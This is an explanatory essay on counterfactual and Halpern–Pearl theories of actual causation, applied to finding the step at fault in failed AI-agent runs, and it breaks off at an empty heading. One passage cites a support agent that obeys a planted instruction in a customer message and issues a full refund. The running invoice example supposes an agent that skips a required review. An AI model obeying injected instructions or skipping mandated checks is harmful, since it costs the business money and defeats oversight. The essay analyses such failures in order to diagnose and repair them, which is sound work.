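# Actual causation and counterfactual tests for finding the step at fault in a failed process

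## What is being asked when someone asks which step was at fault?

Actual causation is the relation between one particular event and another that it brought about, such as a brake failure and yesterday's accident. Philosophers and lawyers have long argued over how to tell when it holds, and in the past twenty-five years computer scientists have added formal definitions. Most tests are counterfactual, meaning they compare what happened with what would have happened if some event had been absent or different. The best known, which courts use as the but-for test, counts an event as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it.

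The tests are useful when a process of many steps fails and someone has to find the step at fault. Investigators do this after accidents, and developers now do it with AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task by repeatedly taking an action and reading the result. The record of the agent's actions, what it observed after each one, and the final outcome is called a trajectory, or run. Finding a mistake in the record is not enough to identify the step at fault. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), who collected failed runs from 127 systems of cooperating agents for *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, point out that one run may contain several mistakes, only some of which lead to the failure.

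"Which step was at fault?" can also mean three different things: which steps the outcome depended on, which of those steps people would call "the" cause, or which step deserves blame.

A forest fire shows how the first two differ. The fire depended on the lightning, the dry weather and the oxygen in the air, yet people easily pick out the lightning, as Quillien and Lucas (2023) observe in *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*. Psychologists call this causal selection. The philosopher David Lewis, whose 1973 theory set off the modern work on counterfactuals and causes, called it "invidious discrimination" and declined to theorise about it. Woodward, in *What Explains Causal Selection?*, thinks Lewis gave up too early, because experiments have found regular patterns in what people pick. For example, when several events were needed together, people tend to pick the abnormal one.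 Woodward adds that the pick may tell a listener where an intervention would do most good. He also expects that people who name the lightning would still agree that dry leaves helped to cause the fire, though he knows of no published experiment on this.

Blame also depends on what someone knew. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) describes a doctor whose drug kills a patient. The death depended entirely on the treatment, but perhaps the doctor should not be blamed if he did not know the drug was dangerous for people with high blood pressure. A court might instead ask what he ought to have known.

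### An invoice that should not have gone out

Suppose a company has an agent bill a client. At step 1 the agent takes the address from the wrong client record. At step 2 it miscalculates the total. At step 3 it skips the review that its instructions require before anything is sent. At step 4 it sends the invoice. A review would have caught and fixed either error.

Each step gets a variable with the value 0 or 1. E1 is 1 if the address is wrong, E2 is 1 if the total is wrong, R is 1 if the agent runs the review, and S is 1 if it sends the invoice. The failure F is that a wrong invoice goes out:

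F = S and not-R and (E1 or E2)

So F is 1 when the agent sends the invoice without reviewing it and the address, the total, or both are wrong. In the recorded run, E1 = 1, E2 = 1, R = 0 and S = 1, so F = 1.

A structural model is a set of variables like this, with an equation for each that fixes how its value depends on the others. Halpern compares the equals sign to an assignment in a programming language, because the right-hand side determines the left and never the reverse. Some values come from outside the model. For example, the agent may have opened the wrong record because two clients have nearly the same name, but the model has no equation for that. It takes E1 = 1 as given, and treats the other three steps in the same way.

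The equations are useful for working out what would happen if something were changed. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, removes that variable's own equation and keeps the others. Hitchcock (2021), in *Pearl on Actual Causation*, works through a chain in which Suzy throws a stone, the stone flies, it hits a window and the window breaks. If the hit is set to 0, the window stays whole, but Suzy still threw and the stone still flew, because an intervention does not change earlier steps in the chain.

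Setting R to 1 in the invoice run leaves E1 and E2 at 1, because the agent did make those mistakes. The review then repairs them and F becomes 0, so the failure depended on the missing review.

This is easy because the steps in the example do not depend on one another, but a real agent's steps do. An odd-looking address might have prompted the agent to check the invoice after all, and then the equation for R would have to include E1. Usually nobody can write such an equation down. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) avoids the need for one by changing one step of a recorded run and letting the agent decide all the later steps again. He repeats this many times, since a language model may choose differently each time in the same situation, and gets a range of outcomes.

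Using a model full of causal arrows to define causation is somewhat odd. Halpern answers that the equations express only the effects of interventions, which people mostly agree on. The equations don't settle which event was an actual cause. Two people can accept every equation and every value in the invoice run and still disagree about which step caused the failure, and the rival definitions of actual cause differ in the same way.

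They can also disagree about the model. Halpern notes that if a model has no variable for smoking, nobody can use it to conclude that smoking gave Sam lung cancer. Likewise, if the invoice model omits R, no test on it can find the missing review at fault. Halpern considers it a merit of the approach that it makes such disagreements explicit, so people can argue over which model represents the situation better. That seems right, though whoever chooses the variables has already made part of the judgment about fault.

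### Choosing the outcome

Someone also has to decide what counts as failure, and that choice can change which step is judged to be at fault. Zhang and colleagues give each run a 1 if the system ultimately fails and a 0 otherwise. Shah has the user supply a function that scores the run between 0 and 1.

Take the invoice run again and set S to 0. No wrong invoice goes out, so F is 0, and the failure depended on sending. But the client now has no invoice at all, and the job is undone. Let G stand for the broader failure that no correct invoice goes out:

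G = not-S or (not-R and (E1 or E2))

With S set to 0, G is still 1. With R set to 1, both F and G are 0. Sending therefore made a difference only to F, while the review made a difference to both. A firm that worries about errors reaching its clients will care about F, but a manager who needs the bill paid will care about G. Advice that the agent should have stopped before step 4 won't help that manager.

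One could also describe the outcome more narrowly, as the sending of this invoice with this wrong address and this wrong total. The outcome would then depend on every step that shaped any of those details. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) reports why Lewis resisted defining events this narrowly. If a poison kills more slowly on a full stomach, then a death defined by its exact time and manner depended on the victim's dinner, but few people would call dinner a cause of the death. F avoids this problem because it does not specify which error the invoice contains.

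### This run and runs in general

Claims about actual causation concern particular events and depend on what actually happened. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) contrasts "David's thirty years of smoking caused his cancer last year", which is a claim of this kind, with "smoking causes lung cancer", which describes a general tendency. Hitchcock adds that people typically make claims about actual causation after the fact, and that these claims bear on moral responsibility and legal liability.

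The invoice agent has tendencies too. Suppose it gets the address right with probability 0.8 and the total right with probability 0.75, runs the review with probability 0.5, and always sends, each independently of the others. When the address is wrong, a wrong invoice goes out half the time, because only a review can prevent it. When the address is right, a wrong invoice goes out only if the total is wrong and the review is skipped, which happens with probability 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. A wrong address therefore makes the failure four times as likely. This comparison describes the agent's runs in general and doesn't settle whether the wrong address contributed to the failure in this particular run.

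No amount of such data would close the gap by itself. *Causes of Effects* explains why in the medical case. To learn whether a treatment made the difference for one patient, someone would have to see that patient both treated and untreated. Statistics can at best put bounds on the answer. Developers are better placed than doctors because they can sometimes restore an agent's situation at an earlier step and rerun it from there, but the agent's choices may vary between runs.

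From the same habits, we can calculate at each point of the recorded run the chance that the agent will still avoid F. F requires a skipped review and at least one error. Before the run starts, the address and the total are both right with probability 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, so at least one is wrong with probability 0.4. F therefore has probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and the agent avoids it with probability 0.8.

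| Point in the run | What could still prevent F | Chance of avoiding F |
|---|---|---|
| Before step 1 | No errors, or a review | 0.8 |
| After step 1, wrong address | A review | 0.5 |
| After step 2, wrong total | A review | 0.5 |
| After step 3, review skipped | Nothing, since the agent always sends | 0 |
| After step 4, invoice sent | Nothing | 0 |

The chance falls twice, at the wrong address and at the skipped review. The column records how the chance changed as the run went on, not which steps the outcome depended on, so the falls shouldn't be read as shares of the fault. The wrong total leaves the chance unchanged only because it came second. If the agent had worked out the total before looking up the address, the fall from 0.8 to 0.5 would have come at the total, even though both mistakes were the same. Sending the invoice leaves the chance unchanged because the agent always sends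 its invoices. If it held back one in ten, a chance of 0.1 would remain after the skipped review, and sending the invoice at step 4 would reduce it to zero.

Because this agent always sends, a developer also can't tell F from G by reading logs, however many there are. The two have the same value in every ordinary run and differ only when someone intervenes on step 4.

### Repairing the system and teaching the agent

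The answer determines what a developer repairs. Shah describes a customer-support agent that reads a message with a planted instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The refund is the visible harm, but it carries out a decision made in the step before, so a repair to the refund call would leave that decision unchanged. Later steps can also look worse than the one where the problem started. In an example from *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a plausible but incorrect input to a tool leads to error messages and failed retries. A method that scores each step separately may pick the last retry. *CausalFlow* (2026) counts a step as responsible if some replacement for it, with the later steps run again, turns the failure into a success,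 so finding the step also identifies one repair that would have worked.

The change that would have saved one run may not be the one that prevents the most failures over many runs, which again depends on how the agent usually behaves. The invoice agent fails in 20% of its runs. It would fail in 12.5% if it always got the address right, and in 10% if it always got the total right. If it always ran the review, it would never fail in this way.

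Which step was at fault also matters for training. In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts tasks, receives rewards and becomes more likely to repeat what was rewarded. In the setup that *Self-Credit* (2026) describes, a whole run receives a single reward of 0 or 1, and all the text the model produced in the run, both reasoning and actions, receives the same credit. *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (Huo, Xing and colleagues, 2026) points out that such training may suppress useful actions because they occurred in failed runs, and reinforce idle ones because they occurred in successful runs. For the invoice agent, a reward of 0 on the recorded run counts against sending invoices exactly as much as against skipping reviews. If the agent instead opens the wrong record and a review then repairs the address, the run receives full reward, and so does the step of opening the wrong record.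 A quarter of this agent's successful runs contain some error that a review repaired. Over enough runs the agent would still learn to use the correct address, since runs with a correct address succeed 87.5% of the time and runs with a wrong one only 50%, but from a handful of runs it could easily learn the opposite.

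## Would the run have succeeded without this step?

In a structural model the but-for test has an exact form. Let X be a variable with the recorded value x, and let Y be the outcome, with the recorded value y. Then X = x is a but-for cause of Y = y if there is some other value x′ such that

setting X to x′ gives Y a value different from y.

Setting X is an intervention. The variables in the invoice model have only two values, which leaves one alternative to try at each step.

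### The test in law and philosophy

Courts in the English-speaking world require the defendant's act to be both an actual cause of the harm and a legal or "proximate" cause. The second requirement rules out harms that are too remote or that came about by coincidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, the but-for test is by far the dominant explicit test for actual cause.

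In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Burrage v. United States* (2014), a prison sentence depended on this test. Burrage had sold heroin to a man who took it with several other drugs and died, and a federal statute set a higher minimum sentence if death "results from" the drug. The government wanted a looser reading of those words, but the court held that they ordinarily require proof that the harm would not have occurred without the defendant's conduct. The higher minimum therefore applied only if the man would have lived without the heroin. According to SCOTUSblog's summary (2014), the court limited its holding to drugs that would not have been enough to kill on their own. It did not decide what should happen when each of two causes would have been enough.

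In philosophy the idea goes back at least to Hume, who wrote in 1748 that "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". He never developed it, and the best-known theory built on it is David Lewis's, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Lewis wrote in 1973 that "we think of a cause as something that makes a difference". Under his definition, an event E causally depends on a distinct event C if both happened and E would not have happened without C.

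Lewis worked out what would have happened by comparing possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have gone. The failure would have been absent without a certain step if some world with neither the step nor the failure is closer to the actual world than any world with the failure but not the step. The closest world normally matches the actual one until just before the change, and events then follow the usual laws.

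To test step 2 of the invoice, we suppose the agent got the total right and keep everything before that step fixed. The address was already wrong at step 1, so it stays wrong. Lewis excludes what he calls backtracking, which here would mean reasoning that if the agent had got the total right, it must have been working more carefully that day and so would have got the address right too.

Lewis counted one event as a cause of another if a chain of dependence connects them, even when the last event doesn't depend on the first, so a cause need not always pass the but-for test. Chains don't help with the invoice, though. For example, the wrong address appearing on the draft came between step 1 and the failure, and it depended on step 1. But the failure didn't depend on the draft's address, because the wrong total would have spoiled the invoice anyway.

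### Two mistakes left out and one blameless step let in

Keep the other steps as recorded and change one at a time. As before, F becomes 0 if the agent runs the review or doesn't send. But if it gets the address right, then

F = S and not-R and (E1 or E2) = 1 and 1 and (0 or 1) = 1

and the invoice still goes out wrong, with the wrong total. Correcting only the total gives the same result, because the address is still wrong. The but-for causes of the failure are therefore the skipped review at step 3 and the sending at step 4. Neither of the actual errors in the invoice is among them.

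This seems wrong in both directions. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the law* lists lawyers who criticize the test in general as over-inclusive, under-inclusive or both.

Neither error is a but-for cause because each was sufficient for the failure without the other. In a run with the right total and no review, the same wrong address would have been a but-for cause. Given the agent's habits from the previous section, 37.5% of its failed runs contain only a wrong address, 50% contain only a wrong total, and 12.5% contain both. In the runs with both, a developer who relied on the test would find no error in the invoice to correct, although correcting both together would have prevented the failure. The Halpern–Pearl definitions extend the but-for test by applying it after other variables have been changed.

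Sending the invoice is a different problem, because it was the agent's job. Nearly every outcome depends on many events like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the defeat of the Spanish Armada, which probably depended on the oxygen over England, the timber in Scotland and the obesity of Henry VIII.

Lawyers use a version of the counterfactual test that fits step 4 well. They ask whether the harm depended on what made the act negligent, not on the act as a whole. In one case, a tree fell on a speeding train. The train would have escaped if it had not been on that line, but it would also have escaped at any other speed, higher or lower. Arguably, then, the accident depended on the train's exact speed and not on its being over the limit. For the invoice, the only thing wrong with sending was that the agent had not reviewed the invoice first. If we add the review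 and keep the sending, the agent fixes the invoice and then sends it. The failure therefore depended on the missing review, which is already on the list as step 3, and sending comes off the list. However, this version of the test can only show whether a known mistake mattered, because someone has to know what was wrong with a step before using it.

### What goes in the step's place?

"Without this step" doesn't specify what happens instead, and the but-for test gives an answer only once people agree on that. In a legal example, a defendant destroys the life preserver on a tug, and a crewman then falls overboard and drowns. If the defendant had not destroyed the life preserver, it might have been there, but we could also imagine that heavy seas would have destroyed it instead.

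The obvious replacements for a step in an agent's run are no action, the agent's typical action at that point, and the best action available.

Deleting a step works badly as a test when the run needs that step. Suppose the wrong address at step 1 is the only error, so the right address would have saved the run. If we delete step 1, the invoice goes out with no address and the run still fails, so we would wrongly conclude that the error made no difference. Deletion hardly makes sense at step 3, where the agent's fault was to do nothing.

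Replacing a step with the agent's typical action has a different problem because it can't detect a mistake that the agent makes every time. This agent always sends its invoices, so if we replace step 4 with its typical action, it still sends the invoice and the failure remains. Sending therefore fails the test that it passed before. At step 3, the agent runs the review half the time, so the replacement removes the failure with probability 0.5. A developer learns from this comparison whether the agent did worse than usual.

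The law of negligence instead compares the act with proper conduct. In vLex's *Actual Causation*, a chapter from a torts casebook, the test is whether the injury would have occurred without the defendant's breach of the duty of care. For the invoice agent, the comparison is with a run that had the right address, the right total and a review.

But "best" needs a limit too. At step 4, the best possible action is to notice both errors, repair them and then send the invoice. If we allow that, almost any failure depends on the last step before it, since a good enough last step could have repaired everything. It is more sensible to let the replacement do only the job of the step it replaces. At step 4, the agent could then only send the invoice as it stands or hold it back.

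### What happens afterwards?

A replacement is still not enough, because the run has to continue from it. If the life preserver had been on the tug, someone would have had to think of using it, throw it in time and throw it far enough. We could assume that the crew would have done whatever they actually did, or try to predict what that crew would have done, or assume that they would have done everything right. An agent's run allows the same three assumptions, which we can call continuation rules. Later steps can be

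- kept as recorded,
- decided afresh by the same agent, or
- made correct.

All three rules leave the earlier steps unchanged. The table gives the chance that the invoice agent avoids F under each rule after one step is corrected. When a rule has the agent decide a step again, the calculation uses the agent's habits from the previous section.

| Corrected step | Later steps kept as recorded | Later steps decided afresh | Later steps made correct |
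|---|---|---|---|
| 1: right address | 0 | 0.875 | 1 |
| 2: right total | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3: review run | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4: invoice held back | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If we keep the later steps as recorded, the verdict is again steps 3 and 4. This rule isolates the effect of a single step, and it is harmless here because the steps in the example don't depend on one another. When steps do depend on one another, the rule can produce nonsense. In an example that philosophers use against Lewis's theory, Gretta cracks an egg, fries it and eats it. If she had not cracked the egg, she would not have fried and eaten it, but the rule keeps those steps. Similarly, if an agent's wrong command led to an error message and the agent spent the next ten steps dealing with it, those ten steps would make no sense in a run where the command was right.

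Letting the agent decide again avoids this and is closest to what Lewis had in mind, since the past stays fixed and the future follows from the change. However, the answer becomes a probability. After the right address, the agent still fails with the probability of 0.125 worked out earlier, so it avoids F with probability 0.875.

The 0.5 for step 2 is the chance that the run succeeds after the total is corrected, but the correction doesn't contribute to that chance. The address is still wrong, so the run succeeds only when the agent happens to run the review. If the total is left wrong and the agent continues from the same point, the run also succeeds half the time. The useful figure is the difference between the chance of success with the correction and the chance without it. Correcting the address raises the chance from 0.5 to 0.875. Correcting the total doesn't raise it at all, though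 only because the total came second.

Lewis treats chance in much the same way. He proposed that an event depends on an earlier one if its chance would have been much lower without the earlier event. The chance of failure is 0.5 after the wrong address and would have been 0.125 after the right one, so the failure probably depended on the address by this standard, though Lewis does not specify how much lower the chance must be. A step can therefore fail the but-for test when later steps are kept as recorded, but pass a probabilistic version of the test when later steps are decided afresh.

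If we assume that every later step is done correctly, every step in the invoice run scores a one. Once the address is right, the agent gets the total right and runs the review. Once the total is right, the review repairs the address. This rule shows whether the run could still have been saved from that point, not whether it would have been. In the tug example, it would mean assuming a perfect throw every time. Since all the steps in the invoice run pass, we need another criterion to pick one of them.

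### The decisive error in Who&When

The best-known formal definition for AI agents comes from Zhang and colleagues, whose collection of failed runs is called Who&When. They consider systems in which one of several agents acts at each step. A mistake is a pair (i, t), meaning that agent i took a wrong action at step t. Z(τ) is 1 if the run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds.

To test a mistake, they keep everything before step t, replace the action at t with a correct one, and adjust the later actions "to ensure correctness". Call the result τ′. Then

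Δ(i, t) = 1 if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0, and otherwise Δ(i, t) = 0.

A mistake with Δ(i, t) = 1 is a decisive error. Several mistakes in one run may qualify, so they collect them in a set and take the earliest:

C(τ) = all pairs (i, t) with Δ(i, t) = 1

(i*, t*) = the pair in C(τ) with the smallest t

This is a but-for test that replaces the action at one step with a correct one and makes all later steps correct too. On a solvable task, meaning one where a run of only correct actions succeeds, the earliest decisive error is always the first mistake. If the first mistake comes at step m, every action before m was correct, so correcting the action at m and all later ones produces a run of only correct actions. That run succeeds, so the mistake at m is a decisive error. No earlier step can be one, because only mistakes are candidates.

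For the invoice this is step 1, the wrong address. The but-for test with later steps as recorded cleared that step completely.

This conclusion follows from Zhang and colleagues' definition, though they don't draw it themselves. It is awkward because they want to separate the mistakes that lead to failure from the ones that don't, and the first mistake may have done no harm. Suppose the agent begins by misspelling the client's name in a search, notices, and searches again with the right spelling. The misspelling is still a mistake, and the run would have succeeded if the first search and every step after it had been correct. The definition would therefore select the misspelling ahead of the wrong address, the wrong total and the skipped review.

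The definition could also be read more weakly, so that the later actions change only as far as the correction requires. Correcting the address would then fix the address on the invoice but not the miscalculated total, which is a separate mistake. The run would still fail, and the earliest decisive error would be the skipped review at step 3. This would be a more useful definition, but it fits the phrase "to ensure correctness" poorly, since an invoice with a wrong total isn't correct. One of the automated methods that Zhang and colleagues test also fits the stronger reading, because a language model goes through the run step by step and stops at the first step it judges to be mistaken. But their human annotators had instructions to choose the agent with the most serious mistake, which need not be the agent that made the first one.

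### Running the same agents again

A newer definition keeps the corrected step but drops the assumption that everything goes right afterwards. Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Broke the System?*, present AgentLocate, a method in which a language model reads a failed run and names the responsible agent and step. They suppose that an oracle can supply the ideal action at every step. For each step t they keep the run up to that point, put the ideal action in place of the recorded one, and simulate the rest with the same agents taking turns in the same way. Writing rerun(τ, t) for the result, they define

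K(τ) = all steps t such that τ fails and rerun(τ, t) succeeds

and they call the earliest step in K(τ) the decisive failure step, whenever K(τ) contains any step at all.

K(τ) may contain no steps. Suppose that the company has no review, that the agent always miscalculates this client's total, and that success means sending a correct invoice. If we correct the address, the agent still gets the total wrong. If we correct the total, the address is still wrong from step 1. If the agent holds the invoice back at step 4, the client gets no invoice. No single correction makes the run succeed, so K(τ) is empty. Under the definition in Who&When, which also makes the later steps correct, the wrong address would still be the decisive error. The empty set seems the better answer here, because the developer can see from it that this agent needed more than one repair.

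The original invoice agent's choices vary, so two developers could apply the definition exactly to the same failed run and name different steps. Suppose we rerun the agent once from each corrected step. The rerun from step 1 succeeds with probability 0.875, in which case step 1 is the decisive failure step. If that rerun fails and the one from step 2 succeeds, the answer is step 2, which happens with probability 0.125 × 0.5 = 0.0625. Step 3 is the answer with the remaining probability of 0.0625.

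The definition can even pick a step where nothing went wrong. Suppose that before step 1 the agent correctly opens the request for the invoice. The ideal action there is the one it took, so the "correction" changes nothing and the agent gets another attempt at the whole job, which avoids F with probability 0.8. Opening the request would then usually be the earliest step in K(τ). Xia and colleagues avoid this in theory by treating each agent's policy as a function that returns a single action in a given situation. If the environment is equally predictable, repeating the same action leads to the same failure. Language models often return different actions in the same situation, so for them the definition would need many reruns and a comparison with reruns in which the step is left unchanged.

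Xia and colleagues use a model to estimate from the recorded run which correction would have reversed the failure, without carrying out the reruns. In one of their examples, a user asks for the likely earnings from collecting bottles, using prices from Wikipedia. One agent repeatedly fails to find the price, and then a second agent, whose job is to validate the work, goes ahead with an assumed price. Xia and colleagues place the earliest decisive failure at the assumed price. But if the first agent had found the right price on its first attempt, the second might well have used it, and by their own definition the decisive step would then be the first failed search. Only a rerun could settle which step was decisive. They also score their method against the labels in Who&When, but the annotators who made those labels had different instructions from the model, which looks for the step whose correction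 would have saved the run with the same agents.

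## How does the Halpern–Pearl definition find causes that the but-for test misses?

The but-for test identified neither error in the invoice as a cause because correcting either one still left the other. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl kept the test but applied it under a contingency. We hold some other variables at chosen values, change the candidate cause, and see whether the outcome changes. They published a definition in 2001 and an updated one in 2005, and Halpern published a modified one in 2015. All three versions limit which contingencies are allowed, because otherwise far too many events would count as causes, but they set different limits.

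### Suzy and Billy

Halpern explains the problem with a well-known example. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and both aim perfectly. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters the bottle. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered it, so her throw is not a but-for cause. This is an example of preemption, in which one event brings about the outcome and thereby stops another from doing so.

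If we suppose that Billy doesn't throw, the bottle shatters only if Suzy throws, and her throw passes the test. But we could just as well suppose that Suzy doesn't throw, and then Billy's throw passes too, although his rock hit nothing. A model with variables only for the two throws and the bottle can't separate them, because swapping the two throws leaves it unchanged. Halpern and Pearl therefore add variables for what happened in between. ST and BT are 1 if Suzy and Billy throw, SH and BH are 1 if their rocks hit the bottle, and BS is 1 if the bottle shatters:

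SH = ST

BH = BT and not-SH

BS = SH or BH

In the actual case BH is 0, because Suzy's rock got there first.

The 2015 version is the easiest to apply, because its contingencies may only freeze variables at their actual values. To test Suzy's throw, we freeze BH at 0 and set ST to 0. SH and BS then become 0, so her throw is a cause. To test Billy's throw, we set BT to 0. Suzy still throws and hits, and freezing other variables at their actual values can't undo that, so BS stays at 1 and his throw is not a cause.

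The scene we imagined for Suzy is strange because Billy throws a perfectly aimed rock at an intact bottle and misses. It isn't a prediction of what would have happened without her throw. Freezing BH removes a backup that played no part in breaking the bottle, which leaves only the route by which her throw actually broke it.

### The three conditions

Let X stand for one or more variables, x for their actual values, and φ for the outcome. [X ← x′] φ means that φ happens once we set X to x′. X = x is an actual cause of φ if it meets three conditions:

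- AC1: X = x and φ both actually happened.
- AC2: φ depends on X = x under some permitted contingency.
- AC3: X is minimal, meaning that no smaller group of its variables meets AC1 and AC2.

AC3 excludes irrelevant events from a cause. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also be a cause of the fire.

AC2 is where the versions differ. In the original version, we divide the model's variables into two groups, Z and W, with X in Z. We then need some values x′ and w for which both of these hold:

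(a) [X ← x′, W ← w] not-φ

(b) [X ← x, W ← w, Z′ ← z] φ, for every subset Z′ of Z, where z stands for the actual values

Part (a) is the but-for test under the contingency W = w, which may differ from what actually happened. Part (b) requires X = x to be enough for the outcome under that contingency, even if we reset any of the variables in Z to their actual values. Part (b) excludes Billy's throw as a cause. His throw meets (a) under the contingency that Suzy doesn't throw. But if we also reset BH to its actual value of 0, the bottle stays whole even though he throws, so (b) fails.

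The 2005 update answered a counterexample from Hopkins and Pearl. A prisoner dies if A loads a gun and B fires it, or if C loads and fires his own gun. In fact A loads, B doesn't fire, and C shoots the prisoner. Under the original definition, A's loading is a cause of the death. We only have to imagine that B fires and C doesn't, and the death then depends on whether A loaded the gun. Halpern and Pearl ruled this out by making (b) stricter:

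(b) [X ← x, W′ ← w, Z′ ← z] φ, for every subset W′ of W and every subset Z′ of Z

The death must now also occur when we make only some of the imagined changes. If C doesn't fire and B does what he actually did, A's loading kills nobody, so it no longer counts as a cause.

Other counterexamples also apply to the updated definition. In one, from Livengood, a candidate wins an election by 17 votes to 2. The definition doesn't count the two votes for the loser as causes of the victory, but it does if we add a third candidate who gets no votes. If eight of the winner's voters switched to the new candidate, the result would be 9 to 2 to 8. If one of the loser's voters then did the same, the winner and the new candidate would tie at nine votes each, so in this scenario the victory depends on that voter.

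The 2015 version disposes of such cases by banning imagined values altogether. AC2 becomes a single requirement. For some x′ and some set W of variables, with w as their actual values,

[X ← x′, W ← w] not-φ

This version doesn't need part (b), because if everything in W has its actual value, setting X to its actual value too reproduces what really happened, including φ. In the election, any eight of the winner's voters together are now a cause, since the other side would have won if all eight had switched to it. The loser's voters are not part of any cause.

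Halpern proves that every but-for cause is a cause under all three versions of the definition, because W can be empty. The skipped review and the sending are therefore still causes in the original invoice run. Since the definitions only add to the causes that the but-for test finds, they don't rule out a blameless step like sending.

The second result is that any event that is part of a cause under the modified definition is a cause by itself under the two older ones. Suppose X1 and X2 together are a cause under the modified definition. If we move X2 into the contingency at its changed value, the outcome depends on X1 alone. The outcome must still happen when X1 keeps its actual value and only X2 changes, because otherwise X2 would be a cause by itself and the pair wouldn't be minimal. The modified definition therefore counts the two invoice errors as one joint cause, while the older definitions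 count each error as a cause.

### The invoice that bounced

The two invoice errors were symmetric, but a small change to the story makes one preempt the other. Suppose that the agent again gets both the address and the total wrong, skips the review and sends the invoice. The post office returns it as undeliverable before anyone reads the total. If it had arrived, the client would have disputed the total. Let B be 1 if the invoice bounces and D be 1 if the client disputes it, and let F now be the failure that the company gets the invoice back unpaid:

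B = E1

D = E2 and not-B

F = B or D

The table shows what happens when we correct one error, with and without freezing another variable.

| Change to the run | B | D | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Right address | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Right address, D frozen at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right total | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Right total, D frozen at 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Right total, B frozen at 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

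Neither error is a but-for cause. If only the address were corrected, the client would receive the invoice and dispute the total, and if only the total were corrected, the invoice would still bounce. But the client didn't actually dispute anything, so we can freeze D at 0. Correcting the address then removes the failure, which makes the wrong address a cause. The wrong total is not a cause, whatever we freeze, because the invoice bounces regardless of the total. The two older versions give the same verdicts, for the same reason that they exclude Billy.

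A developer would probably want this answer. The wrong total needs correcting, but it had no effect on this run. The client's unpaid invoice came back because of the address.

Preemption can also come from a rule. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) describes a bank that checks the credit scores of men and rejects everyone else without a check. Alice, a woman with bad credit, applies for a loan, and the bank rejects her. If she had been a man, the bank would have checked her score and rejected her anyway. If her score had been good, the bank would still have rejected her without looking at it. So neither her gender nor her credit score is a but-for cause. But Alice did not fail a credit check. If we hold that fact fixed and change her gender, she gets the loan, so her gender is a cause of the rejection and her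 credit score is not.

### Removing the backups first

Another way to handle preemption is to remove the backup causes before applying the but-for test. Khan, Mehmood and Zilles (2026), in *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains*, do this in the situation calculus, a logical language that describes a history as a sequence of actions from a starting situation. In the simplest case, they define the primary cause of an outcome as the action that made it true and after which it stayed true. Their test replaces this action with one that does nothing. If another action then becomes the primary cause, they replace that too, and so on until none remains. They prove that the outcome then disappears or the remaining sequence of actions becomes impossible, unless the conditions for the outcome were already in place at the start.

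The main example is a nuclear reactor whose core starts at −50 degrees. A pipe ruptures at second 5, and the temperature rises by 35 degrees per second. At second 15 the cooling system also fails, and the rise speeds up to 100 degrees per second. When someone repairs the pipe at second 26, the core is at 1,400 degrees, past the danger mark of 1,000. The cooling failure is the primary cause. Without it, the ruptured pipe would have brought the core to only 685 degrees by then. If the repair had come after second 35, the rupture alone would have taken the core past 1,000 degrees. It would then have been a backup cause, and the test would have removed it too. When changes are gradual, a backup can therefore come earlier in the sequence than the cause that preempted it.

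We can apply the same procedure to the original invoice run, where the outcome to explain is a wrong entry in the draft. The wrong address at step 1 produces this outcome. If the agent does nothing at step 1, the wrong total at step 2 becomes the primary cause. If the agent does nothing at either step, the draft has no wrong entry. The wrong address is therefore the primary cause and the wrong total a backup, but only because the address error came first. The modified Halpern–Pearl definition treats the two errors alike here and distinguishes them only when the model includes something like the bounce.

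Khan and colleagues warn that their theorem doesn't prove their definition correct. Even if someone defined the cause as the last action in the sequence that had any effect, the outcome would still disappear once the procedure had run. The removal test can therefore support a choice of cause, but it can't determine which action is the cause. It also covers only primary causes, not the earlier actions that made them possible.

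### Preventing a danger that never existed

Philosophers have also criticized the Halpern–Pearl definitions for finding too many causes. In a case called bogus prevention, an assassin has poison but changes his mind and doesn't use it. A bodyguard, unaware of this, puts an antidote in the victim's coffee. The victim drinks it and survives. Halpern says most people would not call the antidote a cause of the survival, but it is one under the original and updated definitions. They allow us to suppose that the assassin used the poison, in which case the victim's survival depends on the antidote.

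Under the modified definition, the antidote alone is not a cause, because the test must hold the poison at its actual value, and there was no poison. But the antidote is part of a cause, together with the assassin's restraint, because the victim would have died if the assassin had used poison and there had been no antidote. Halpern doesn't find this unreasonable, though he accepts that intuitions may differ.

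An agent that reviews an error-free invoice is in the same position as the bodyguard. Under the older definitions, the review is a cause of the correct invoice. A developer who assigned credit this way would credit every safeguard in every successful run, even when there was nothing to catch.

The modified definition does worse on a second version of the story. This time the assassin poisons the coffee, but only because he saw the bodyguard add the antidote, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. Without the antidote there would have been no poison, and the victim would have survived anyway. But if we hold the poisoning fixed and remove the antidote, the victim dies. The antidote is therefore a cause of the survival under all three definitions, although it only neutralised a danger that it had caused.

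Halpern replies by adding a normality condition, which excludes contingencies that are less normal than what actually happened. It excludes a world where the assassin uses the poison without any antidote, because that world contradicts the story about why he used it. This gives the expected answer, but the definition now needs a ranking of how normal different worlds are, which the equations don't contain. Halpern knows of no convincing way to show that any definition is the right one, and thinks the most one can show is that a definition is useful.

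### Freezing an action after removing the reason for it

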